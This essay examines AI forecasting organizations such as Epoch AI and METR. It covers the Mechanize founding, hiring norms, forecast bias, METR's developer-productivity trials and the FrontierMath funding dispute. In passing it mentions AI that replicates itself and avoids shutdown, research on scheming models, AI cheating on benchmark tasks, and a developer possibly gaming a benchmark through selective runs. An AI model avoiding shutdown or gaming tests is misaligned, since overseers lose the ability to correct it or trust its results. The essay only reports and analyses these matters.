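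Epoch AI says four people left for the company, Besiroglu "and three other employees", but only three founders announced it. The fourth presumably joined as an early employee. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports that Barnett had already left Epoch AI when the news broke, while Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for "another month or so".

People who knew the founders disagreed about whether the founders had changed sides. thezvi collected many of the reactions in *You Better Mechanize*. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, found it jarring that people who built evaluations would use that work to speed up AI. Besiroglu told him that the founders had never been part of the AI safety community. Ngo replied that they had benefited enough from engaging with it for his criticism to stand. Tao Lin, who had talked with all three founders over several years, said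 they discussed safety in good faith but never seemed opposed to acceleration, so he didn't feel betrayed.

Mechanize also fits what its founders believed. On a podcast, Besiroglu and Erdil said they didn't expect an AI that could do everything a remote worker does until 2040 to 2045. thezvi thinks they are badly wrong about this and much else, but he could see why people with those beliefs would start the company. An employer who knew their views could have guessed that they might start something like it.

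Mechanize has since done well. It sells simulated workplaces to leading AI companies. A model attempts a task, such as debugging an application, and receives a grade, which the AI company uses as a reward signal in training. Mechanize is concentrating on software engineering for now. In May 2026 it released GBA Eval, which gives a coding agent 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator from scratch, according to the Chinese news report *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (凤凰网, 2026).

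In August 2026 Google was negotiating to hire some of Mechanize's roughly 35 staff and license its technology for more than $1.5 billion, according to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*. Google had completed the deal by 12 September, and Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed him at Google DeepMind from August, according to 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). The companies didn't disclose the final terms. Mechanize still exists, and its former chief of staff, Guive Assadi, now describes himself as its chief executive, according to the job site Simplify.

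The critics were therefore right that the founders would end up helping a leading AI developer. It is harder to say how much sooner advanced AI will arrive as a result. Anthony Aguirre, who was sad to see Mechanize launch, pointed out that many of the world's biggest companies were already trying to automate human labor. But Google wouldn't have discussed paying $1.5 billion for something it could easily get elsewhere.

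### What does Sevilla believe?

Sevilla's views don't all fall on one side. Setting out his personal views online, he put the chance that AI will be bad for humans overall at 15% and supported somewhat faster development. He expected AI to bring very significant benefits by 2030 and to automate nearly all of society by about 2045. He opposed export controls and thought AI would go better if countries treated it as a general-purpose technology rather than a military one. Yet he thought it unlikely that anyone would find a robust way to align AI, which many people would consider a reason to slow down.

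He insisted that these were not Epoch AI's views. He said that his employees held a range of opinions and that Epoch AI needed that range to work out what would happen. He also said he had turned down chances to join major AI companies because he thought his work at Epoch AI did more good.

A director's opinions are hard to separate from the organization's, because the director helps decide whom it hires and what it studies. Epoch AI also reposted Mechanize's announcement and wished the founders luck, which one critic took as tacit approval. Wishing former colleagues luck is ordinary politeness, but outsiders who had just read Sevilla's case for faster AI could easily take it as support for the company.

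Some of Sevilla's critics went further and asked whether reducing existential risk motivated him at all. Neel Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher who had defended Epoch AI's podcast, thought it was one of his motives and that he and his critics mainly disagreed about facts. Another commenter argued that Sevilla would continue his work even if it slightly increased the risk, because he considered it unfair to make people alive today wait for AI's benefits.

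The critics' best evidence was Sevilla's answer about delay. He said he wouldn't accept a 100-year wait that cut the chance of a bad outcome from 15% to 1%, because nearly everyone he knew would be dead by then. He would seriously consider it if it cut the risk a hundredfold.

Someone can give that answer and still care a great deal about extinction. On the earlier assumption that each year of delay means 30 million deaths, a century of delay means 3 billion. Even if every bad outcome meant extinction, lowering its probability by 14 percentage points would save only about 1.1 billion of the 8 billion people alive today, in expectation. Someone who cares about extinction mostly for the sake of people now living should therefore turn the offer down.

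Sevilla's remarks about his family caused a separate argument. One commenter noted that a politician mustn't give his own mother more weight than any other constituent, and thought that people whose work on AI puts strangers at risk might have a similar duty. Another replied that Epoch AI could help Sevilla's relatives only by helping everyone alive, so his position was more like that of a politician who wants a better world for his children. The reply seems right. Sevilla has no conflict of interest here, but he does give future generations less weight than his critics do.

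One participant doubted that the question about Sevilla's motives had a clear answer. Sevilla may think that informing people about something important tends to do good, without having chosen the work to achieve a particular goal. People give to GiveDirectly, a charity that hands cash to poor families, for similar reasons. This explanation fits the record best. Sevilla says he helped start Epoch AI partly to learn about AI risk, and he still takes the risk seriously, but he describes Epoch AI's purpose as public understanding.

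If an organization's staff hold different views on AI risk, a dispute like this is a reason to write down how it chooses projects. If the rule is clear, a worried employee can object to a project for breaking it, without having to prove anything about the director's motives.

### When disagreement improves a forecast

Sevilla's claim that a range of opinions helps Epoch AI has some mathematics behind it. The social scientist Scott Page popularized an identity about groups that average their forecasts. Let $x_i$ be the forecast of person $i$ in a group of $n$, let $\bar{x}$ be the group's average and let $t$ be the true value. Each person's error is the sum of their distance from the group and the group's distance from the truth:

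$$x_i - t = (x_i - \bar{x}) + (\bar{x} - t).$$

If we square both sides and average over the group, the cross term disappears, because distances from an average sum to zero. Rearranging gives

$$(\bar{x} - t)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - t)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2.$$

The squared error of a group's average forecast equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose two groups of three people forecast the year AI will reach some level of capability. The varied group says 2028, 2032 and 2045, which average 2035. The similar group says 2028, 2029 and 2030, which average 2029.

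| Group | True year | Members' average squared error | Variance | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 2033 | 56.7 | 52.7 | 4 |
| Similar | 2033 | 16.7 | 0.7 | 16 |
| Varied | 2029 | 88.7 | 52.7 | 36 |
| Similar | 2029 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

If the true year is 2033, the varied group's average forecast is closer than the similar group's, even though its members are further from the truth on average. One member is 12 years too late, but the other two are 5 years and 1 year too early, so their errors partly cancel and the group's average is only 2 years too late. If the true year is 2029, the similar group's average is exactly right and the varied group's is 6 years too late. The varied group's average is closer only if the true year is later than 2032.

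The identity therefore doesn't prove that an organization should hire people who disagree. More variance helps only if average individual error rises by less, and nobody can check that until the true year is known. Hiring someone who expects AI in the year 3000 would raise the variance whether or not it made the group's forecast more accurate.

A more useful question is how one new colleague would change the average. Suppose the similar group hires a fourth person, who expects 2045. The average moves from 2029 to 2033. If the true year is 2033, the group's average is now exactly right, even though the newcomer's own forecast is the least accurate. Any newcomer with a forecast between 2029 and 2061 would have brought the average closer to 2033. But if the true year is 2029, the average was already right, and hiring the person who expects 2045 makes it four years too late.

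If 2029 and 2033 are equally likely, the expected squared error is 8 with or without the hire. If 2045 is a third equally likely date, hiring the skeptic lowers the expected squared error from about 91 to about 53. The hire limits the error if AI arrives much later than the others expect. This protection matters more for timelines than for many other forecasts, because AI can't arrive before today but could take many decades.

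Epoch AI doesn't usually publish an average of its staff's views, so the identity applies to it only loosely. A skeptical colleague may help more by finding the flaw in a draft than by contributing to an average. But both benefits come from different beliefs about what will happen, and two people can agree that advanced AI is 30 years away while one wants it sooner and the other dreads it. In principle, an organization could get all the variety of belief it needs without hiring anyone who would want to found a company like Mechanize.

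### Leong's case for careful hiring

When Mechanize launched, Chris Leong called its founding "a massive burning of the commons" and argued that forecasting organizations needed to be more careful about whom they hire. He agreed that they benefit from staff with varied views, who counter each other's biases. But he thought this works only if people who are less worried about AI don't use what they learn to "cash in on the AI boom". Otherwise, he argued, others will stop sharing information freely with forecasters.

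Leong also thought that employers should look beyond the job itself and ask whether a candidate is someone they want to empower, since hiring people gives them skills and standing. He didn't think this required agreement about AI. He would trust someone honest, wise and responsible even if their views were the opposite of his own.

An Epoch AI employee replied that this attitude would lead to an intellectual bubble. The employee wrote that people will naturally use what they learn for whatever purposes they think best, and that it would be bad for the safety community to rely only on forecasts from committed safety advocates. Leong answered that he was talking about whom to fund and hire, and that everyone should listen to the best forecasters regardless of their beliefs. But if funders won't pay skeptical forecasters, there will be fewer skeptical forecasts.

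Leong compared the restraint he wanted to the confidentiality that lets people talk freely to doctors and lawyers. One of his critics pointed out that a doctor's duty covers particular information, such as a patient's records, and that doctors accept it in advance. Leong seemed to want a much broader rule, that nobody could use anything they learned from a collaborator against that collaborator's interests. Applied consistently, this rule would mean that people who leave OpenAI because they fear its technology could use what they had learned there only in ways that OpenAI would approve of.

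That is a serious objection, because critics of AI companies depend heavily on former employees. The same critic then asked what information Mechanize's founders had misused, and Leong answered that they were recklessly accelerating AI. So he objected mainly to what the company does, and a confidentiality rule wouldn't prevent that, because the founders could have built Mechanize while keeping every secret.

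Another commenter thought Epoch AI's mistake was giving Besiroglu influence over its projects, rather than hiring people who disagreed about AI risk. Leong doubted that an employer could keep a competent person out of management forever without damaging the work environment. The commenter disagreed, saying that many people are excellent at their jobs but poor at deciding what others should work on. Besiroglu was already associate director when Epoch AI announced itself in 2022, so it would have been too late to keep him out of management.

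Judging managers by the projects they choose is fairer than judging employees by their beliefs, because the employer can explain its decision and the manager can improve. But a manager who chooses benchmarks that help developers has failed only if the organization sees faster AI development as a downside, and Epoch AI doesn't.

### Free belief with limits on conduct

One of Leong's critics described a dilemma. If an organization accepts that its staff will have different ideas about what is ethical, some may start companies like Mechanize. If it hires only people who expect AI soon and think it very dangerous, its forecasts will repeat those beliefs.

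Leong replied by proposing a middle course, in the form of a ChatGPT answer that he said he had read in full and endorsed. Staff could hold any view about timelines or risk, but they would accept norms, and possibly contracts, against conduct that undermined the organization's mission, such as founding a company to speed up AI. The answer's analogy was journalism, where reporters disagree about politics but agree not to take bribes from the people they cover.

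An employee who later founds a company isn't very close to a reporter who takes a bribe, because a bribe corrupts the reporter's work while she is doing it, and founding a company next year doesn't make last year's data false. The comparison would be closer if the employee shaded a forecast, or steered Epoch AI toward a project, because she was already planning the company.

The critic wasn't persuaded. The angry response to Mechanize showed that the community already had a social norm against AI startups, and that norm hadn't stopped the founders. A norm strong enough to stop them would drive away anyone who didn't share the beliefs behind it, so the organization would still be selecting for conformity.

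Requiring staff to promise never to work on speeding AI up could shift an organization's forecasts, even if it never asks applicants about timelines. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of the good applicants expect advanced AI in 2030 and half in 2045, so that their average forecast is between 2037 and 2038. Of the applicants who expect AI in 2030, 90% agree to the promise, because most of them are frightened of it, while only 40% of those who expect it in 2045 agree. The average forecast among the people who can still be hired is then between 2034 and 2035, about three years earlier than before.

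How far the forecast moves depends on how closely people's timelines correlate with their attitudes to acceleration. If 80% of both groups made the promise, the forecast wouldn't move. One participant described several kinds of people who might agree to such a norm without expecting AI soon. Some have long timelines but still think the risk is high. Others are unsure about timelines, or put the risk at only about one in a thousand and think even that is a lot. The critic is therefore wrong that a strong norm must produce uniform forecasts, but right that it will probably exclude some of the people who would be most useful for challenging them, a point conceded in the ChatGPT answer.

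The middle course has another drawback for Epoch AI in particular. An organization that made it a rule to welcome Hobbhahn's departure to Apollo and condemn Besiroglu's to Mechanize would be treating acceleration as bad, so it would no longer be neutral on the question. METR could adopt the rule more easily because it has a safety mission, though it would still lose some skeptical applicants.

### What could an employer enforce?

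In California, where Mechanize is based, a contract barring employees from founding such a company would almost certainly be unenforceable. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains someone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. The exceptions mostly concern owners who sell or leave a business. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's supreme court refused to add an exception for narrow restraints on employees. A law in force since 2024 extends the ban to contracts signed in other states and lets employees sue an employer who tries to enforce a void contract.

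Many other states enforce reasonable noncompete agreements, but a promise not to speed AI up would be hard to enforce even there. Courts usually require the employer to show that it is protecting something like a trade secret or its customers. A nonprofit that publishes most of what it learns would struggle to show this, and "speeding AI up" is so broad that it could describe many software jobs.

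California does let employers protect confidential information. Epoch AI could forbid departing staff from taking private benchmark problems, unpublished results or anything a client told it in confidence. This would address Leong's most specific worry, that people will stop talking to forecasters. It can also charge departing staff for work it owns, as Sevilla has suggested. Before Mechanize's founders left, Epoch AI had run pilot benchmarks on software engineering and remote work, which are close to what Mechanize sells. A written agreement about what the founders could take would have reassured people more than Barnett's word that they didn't plan to make meaningful use of such material.

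An employer also has much more say over what people do while they still work for it. Besiroglu and Erdil expected to remain at Epoch AI for about a month after announcing a company that would sell to AI developers. Erdil and Barnett had debated AI timelines on Epoch AI's podcast about three weeks before the launch. If they were already planning the company then, listeners should have been told. One commenter worried in general terms about optimists finding financial opportunities that depend on their staying optimistic. The reported Google deal works out at more than $40 million per employee, which suggests how large those opportunities can be.

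A sensible rule would require staff to tell their managers once they are seriously planning to found or join an organization with a stake in Epoch AI's results. They would then stop working on related benchmarks and forecasts, and Epoch AI would disclose the plan alongside any of their work it published in the meantime. The rule should apply equally to someone leaving to start a safety group, who may need worrying results to attract donors, so it would be compatible with neutrality about acceleration. It wouldn't have prevented the founding of Mechanize, but neither would anything else an employer can lawfully do in California, except not hiring the founders.

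Funders who can't accept that could support several organizations with different hiring policies. Leong later suggested creating a competitor to Epoch AI, staffed by people whom others could trust with sensitive findings but who needn't all agree. Someone at Epoch AI welcomed the idea and named METR and the AI Futures Project among the groups already doing overlapping work. Page's identity also applies to an average across organizations, so a safety group that loses its skeptics could still use forecasts from people it wouldn't hire. It would gain much less if those forecasts were based on its own data.

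## Do an organization's beliefs about AI risk bias its forecasts?

A safety group that loses its skeptics should worry about its forecasts only if its beliefs about risk affect those forecasts. People who fear AI tend to expect it soon, but their forecasts may have caused their fear. Someone who concludes that AI will outdo people within five years has good reason to be frightened, and perhaps to join a safety group, while someone who expects it in 2060 may find other things to do. Fear and short timelines would therefore go together even if everyone had read the evidence correctly.

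Bias here means a tendency to err in one direction because of what the forecaster wants or already believes. Caution about inductive risk is different, since an organization can honestly estimate a probability of 10% and then decide that 10% is high enough to issue a warning. Bias could enter at four stages.

| Stage | Slant toward rapid progress | Slant toward slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | Test AI only on short, self-contained coding tasks | Test AI only on huge, old codebases |
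| Method | Count cheating as success | Count cheating as failure, even if the model could have done the task honestly |
| Headline | Announce that developers overrate AI and omit that it slowed them down | Announce that AI slows developers down and omit which developers, and when |
| Decision to publish | Shelve a study that finds little progress | Shelve a study that finds a lot |

Any one of these choices could have an innocent explanation, but a series of choices by one organization that leaned the same way year after year would be more worrying.

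### Which way would the bias run?

The usual guess is that people who fear AI will predict it too early, because short timelines make their work urgent, help them raise money and give legislators a reason to act now. People who sell AI also have a reason to favor short timelines, because investors will pay more for a company that may soon automate office work. When a safety group and an AI developer both say AI is coming soon, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

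A safety group might instead play down progress for fear of starting a race, and a developer might do so to put off regulation. One critic of Mechanize's founders suspected that they had talked themselves into long timelines so that they could work on an exciting project without expecting it to wreck the economy. The critic had no direct evidence of their motives, and skeptics who accuse safety groups of talking themselves into short timelines rarely have any either.

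A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* argued that people worried about AI have more to lose by changing their minds than superforecasters do. The reader reasoned that worried people may be among the most important in history if they are right, while a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2% or 3%. That seems plausible, although a superforecaster known for predicting slow change also has a reputation to protect.

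### Twenty-two people who couldn't persuade each other

In April and May 2023, the institute tried to find out why thoughtful people disagree so much about AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the project an "adversarial collaboration" in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, meaning that opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. Eleven participants were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI and were worried about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of the worried participants.

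Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued online and in video calls, where each had to summarize the other's views. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

The median skeptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little even to that small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three gave policy responses to AI as the reason. By the end, both groups could summarize each other's best arguments well, so simple misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

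The participants also forecast dozens of nearer events. The table gives each group's median probability that something would happen by 2030.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI meets the study's test for coding | 65% | 70% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% |
| Researchers find a solution to alignment | 5% | 5% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% |
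| Evidence of misalignment appears | 40% | 1% |
| The government requires testing of models before deployment | 80% | 10% |

The skeptics gave higher probabilities than the concerned group for coding and mathematics, the opposite of what we would expect if fear simply made people overrate AI. But the concerned group expected faster progress in robotics. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the skeptics. They disagreed much more about whether AI would develop dangerous aims and how governments would respond.

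Even when the two groups agreed about a trend, they disagreed about what it meant. The median skeptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% whether or not AI met the coding test. The concerned group's median was 25% if AI met it and, by the researchers' calculation, 16% if it didn't. Learning whether METR or a similar group had found the dangerous capabilities in the table would do the most to bring a typical pair closer, but the researchers expected it to narrow that pair's gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

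This helps organizations that publish trend data, because a skeptic and a worried researcher can both use and check a count of chips or a chart of benchmark scores. A long-range forecast of catastrophe depends much more on the forecaster's view of the world. The skeptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Most evidence about human forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within two years, so nobody has a track record that shows whose forecasts about 2100 to trust.

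The project doesn't show which group was biased, and both may have been. Rosenberg and colleagues raise the possibility that something other than rational argument sustains the disagreement. Both groups gave weight to their peers' views, for example. The skeptics' median estimate would rise to 1% if superforecasters as a group changed their minds about AI risk, and the concerned group's would fall to 6% if highly respected alignment researchers changed theirs. But following people whose judgment one trusts can be sensible, and the researchers thought this was a more likely explanation than social pressure.

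People also fail to converge in arguments about subjects other than AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars who answered said an adversarial collaboration had led to changed beliefs, about 24% said it hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

### METR's trial with developers

METR's best-known experiment found that AI reduced developers' productivity. If METR's fear of AI biased its research, one would instead expect it to find that AI is very useful, or at least to publicize such findings more eagerly. In the experiment, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025), 16 developers did 246 real tasks on large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR paid them $150 an hour.

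Each developer listed tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task, so developers couldn't choose easier work for the tasks where AI was allowed. When allowed to use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine learning experts 38%. Tasks instead took 19% longer when developers could use AI. Afterwards, the developers still estimated that it had cut their time by 20%.

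METR (2025) says it considered titling its main chart "Developers Overestimate Speedup" but chose instead to say that AI had slowed these developers down. There were good reasons for the softer title. The evidence that developers overrated AI was stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down, and many METR researchers thought AI was advancing quickly and worried that people would dismiss it. But they reasoned that if they were overrating AI, playing down the slowdown would mislead readers. They reported the slowdown prominently and put as much context as they could into the title and subtitle.

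Few organizations explain how their own beliefs might have distorted a headline. A cynic could object that "AI slows developers down" was also more likely to spread, though METR says it does not seek attention at the expense of accuracy.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer AI tools and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) published the results but warned readers not to trust them much.

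| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second experiment, original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second experiment, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for half their tasks. Some refused to take part, though METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20.

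Leaving tasks out of the study could hide a very large effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. (Apart from the long task, the numbers are invented.) The ten tasks take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If he leaves out the long task, the measured saving is zero. METR therefore thinks its new estimates probably understate how much AI helped, but it can't tell by how much.

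### How much one unwelcome result shows

The original trial is good evidence that METR will publish a result that conflicts with its staff's expectations. The slowdown it found was also in tension with METR's own time-horizon estimates. METR takes no money from AI companies, so no sponsor stood to lose from the finding.

Publishing an unwelcome result is only weak evidence that METR has no bias. Suppose an organization has finished three studies with results it dislikes. An honest organization publishes all three, while a biased one that shelves each with a probability of one half still has a 7 in 8 chance of publishing at least one. If a reader initially thought the organization was equally likely to be honest or biased, learning that it had published at least one unwelcome result should lower her estimate of the chance of bias only from 50% to about 47%. To learn more, she would need to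 know about the studies it didn't publish.

Bias can also affect how hard researchers look for mistakes. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five had contributed. This was careful work, but people often check surprising results more thoroughly than expected ones. If the trial had found that AI cut completion time by 24%, as the developers predicted, METR might have stopped checking sooner. METR's explanation of why the second experiment understated AI's benefits also fits what many of its researchers already believed. The explanation is still convincing, because the developers described the problem themselves and METR released the data so that others could check its analysis.

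People who worry about AI don't always exaggerate what it can do, and it isn't clear that METR's staff do. In METR's survey on how much AI had increased the value of people's work (2026), its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup. METR suspected they were thinking of earlier findings that people overrate AI's help. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that seven of its technical staff had completed tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with Claude Code. Its author called this a "soft upper bound" and thought the true gain in productivity was substantially lower.

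### Can track records settle it?

Some safety-minded forecasters have had impressive successes. 80,000 Hours credits Daniel Kokotajlo with predicting, in 2021, the rise of chatbots, $100 million training runs, sweeping export controls on AI chips and models that reason step by step. A list of successes doesn't show how many other predictions failed, but the ones listed here were far from obvious more than a year before ChatGPT.

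His AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* on its predictions for 2025. It judged that the quantitative measures had progressed at only about 65% of the scenario's pace, though most of the qualitative predictions were on track. In December 2025 the project pushed back its model's date for fully automated coding by several years, then moved its forecasts earlier again in 2026. Announcing the delay counts against alarmism, but revisions in both directions don't show that its forecasts are right on average.

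Forecasters who expected slower progress have made errors too. Rosenberg and colleagues report that superforecasters in a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament predicted AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while experts predicted 2030. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its current panel is substantially underestimating progress.

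Besiroglu and Erdil, former Epoch AI employees who started Mechanize, expect remote work to be fully automated in the 2040s, so it is too early to judge their forecasts. Fast progress on benchmarks is some evidence against those dates. But much of their argument was about how hard it is to turn intelligence into useful action, which benchmarks often don't measure.

None of this can show whether neutral or mission-led organizations forecast better. Errors in AI forecasts tend to occur together, because unexpectedly fast progress makes many milestones arrive early. If an organization makes $n$ forecasts whose errors are equally variable and have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, they reveal only as much about its average error as

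$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasts would. With a correlation of 0.5, 20 forecasts are worth about 1.9 independent ones, and even a million would be worth less than 2. An organization that expects fast progress could therefore look brilliant on 20 questions because it was right about one thing.

Organizations are also hard to compare because there are only a few, they answer different questions, and the AI Futures Project bases its model partly on METR's data. Averaging their forecasts, which Page's identity might otherwise support, can't cancel an error they all share. A fairer test would have neutral and mission-led groups forecast the same near-term questions for many years, including some when progress is slower than all of them expected.

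### What sponsorship does to drug trials

Medicine has enough studies to measure the effects of funding. In a 2017 Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh and colleagues drew on 75 papers to compare manufacturer-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Manufacturer-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favorable results on effectiveness (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51).

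If half of the studies without manufacturer funding favored a product, about 64% of manufacturer-funded studies would report favorable results and 67% would reach favorable conclusions. Some of this difference may not be due to bias, because companies have a reason to pay for trials of drugs that are likely to work. But it is harder to excuse the finding that the conclusions of manufacturer-funded studies agreed with their results less often than those of other studies did.

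Standard checks of study quality didn't explain the difference. Manufacturer-funded studies did about as well as other studies on most of them and better on blinding. A company can run an otherwise well-run trial that compares its drug with too low a dose of a rival's, or leave an unfavorable outcome out of the report. Forecasters can do much the same by choosing a benchmark or headline that suits their views, so accurate numbers and sound methods aren't enough to rule out bias.

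The effect sizes themselves don't apply to AI forecasting, because a drug company sells the product in the trial and everyone knows which result it wants. The closest parallel is an AI developer paying Epoch AI to evaluate its model. A safety donor has no product to sell and, like Coefficient Giving, may want accurate forecasts for its own decisions.

There is also little to compare the donor-funded forecasters with. Coefficient Giving has funded Epoch AI, AI Impacts, Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute, whatever their positions on acceleration. If its money slanted all their forecasts in the same direction, detecting the slant would require comparing them with forecasters who had never depended on safety donors, not just with each other.

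### Is AI safety research too insular?

These organizations have social ties as well as financial ones. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field in which researchers and funders often share friends, offices and online forums, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. The article warns that people in such a small community may mistake groupthink for truth.

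The article cites a paper that compares research on scheming AI with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. The paper warns that researchers who fear AI may read too much into its behavior. It calls for better evidence of scheming because it treats the risk as serious.

Defenders of the field point out that academics dismissed it as fringe until recently, and that universities can't match the computing power of AI companies. They also think peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields. The reviews can also be poor, since some overworked computer scientists now have ChatGPT do their reviewing. Machine learning researchers of all kinds post papers online without waiting for peer review.

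This is a good reason to publish quickly, but not a reason to have colleagues and friends check the work. An organization could pay a skeptical economist to criticize a draft within a week. METR did something similar when it collected outside experts' predictions for its developer trial. Because those predictions were on record, nobody could plausibly claim that the slowdown had been obvious all along.

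An organization that is neutral about AI acceleration can still be insular. One admirer praised Epoch AI for creating its own intellectual culture, whose shared ideas included long timelines and optimism about alignment. The admirer valued this because views on AGI elsewhere seemed "suspiciously correlated", as if people had picked them up from friends. But Epoch AI's employees can pick up long timelines from friends too. A critic thought Epoch AI had responded to claims of short timelines with something closer to disgust than curiosity, though the critic's example was a single conversation from years earlier. A team member disagreed and said their own timelines had become shorter.

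## Does taking a side reduce trust in published estimates?

An accurate forecast does little good if the people who need it don't believe it. Sevilla's case for neutrality assumes that some of those people would stop trusting Epoch AI if it took a position on acceleration. But the best-documented loss of trust in Epoch AI came from OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, which Epoch AI hadn't disclosed to the public, and not from advocacy.

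### The FrontierMath funding dispute

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a math benchmark, in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote new, unpublished problems for it, so that AI models couldn't have seen the answers in training. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI updated its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its support, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

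The acknowledgment didn't mention who owned the problems or who could see them. Epoch AI disclosed this in January 2025, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, after a contractor complained online that contributors didn't know about OpenAI's role. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned. It also had their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 problems that Epoch AI was still finalizing, which OpenAI would receive without solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's model on FrontierMath and publish the score, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

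Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the funding publicly. It asked before the November launch and got permission around the time of the o3 announcement. But the contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It told some of them, without naming the company, but did not tell many others.

Some contributors would probably have refused to write problems for OpenAI. One participant in the online discussion pointed out that many people will work for less at a nonprofit funded mostly by Open Philanthropy than on a project commissioned by OpenAI. Others may have thought they were helping to build a warning system for dangerous AI that an AI company couldn't use to improve its models.

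The arrangement also made o3's score harder to interpret. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but the agreement was only verbal. A company can benefit from a test without training on it, by running many versions of a model and keeping whichever scores best. An OpenAI employee denied that the company had used FrontierMath to guide o3's development. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed the score was accurate but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the holdout set.

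The economist Paul Romer thought that the holdout set would be nearly worthless because OpenAI would have the problems and could pay mathematicians to solve them. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch AI assess o3 independently. That prediction was wrong, as Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and reported a score of about 10%. This didn't show that OpenAI had lied, because the released model differed from the one in the December demonstration, and OpenAI may have used more computation and a different selection of problems. But Epoch AI had published a result that must have been unwelcome to its client. Romer's point about the holdout set still stands, since a company that has the questions can prepare for them.

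Much of the public criticism was aimed at OpenAI. Gary Marcus, a prominent skeptic about AI progress, called its presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" (Meyer, 2025). Epoch AI suffered mainly because people had taken it for an independent examiner. One commenter didn't mind that it took OpenAI's money, but said that hiding this would stop people from trusting it in future. AI companies and donors have kept paying Epoch AI since then, so it evidently kept their confidence, but nobody seems to have measured whether mathematicians or ordinary readers trust it less.

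### What Epoch AI changed

Epoch AI called its communication with contributors inadequate. It promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both to the public without being asked. It now states on the page for *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

According to the same page, Epoch AI announced in June 2026 that 42% of FrontierMath's problems had contained errors. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Fully disclosing the funding from the start wouldn't have fixed these errors, and readers who completely trusted Epoch AI's motives would still have been relying on a flawed test.

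Epoch AI also negotiated better terms for its newer benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of math problems that were unsolved when Epoch AI selected them. Each problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks whether a proposed solution works. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* sets out who can use the verifiers.

| | Original FrontierMath | Open Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | OpenAI owns the problems it commissioned | Epoch AI |
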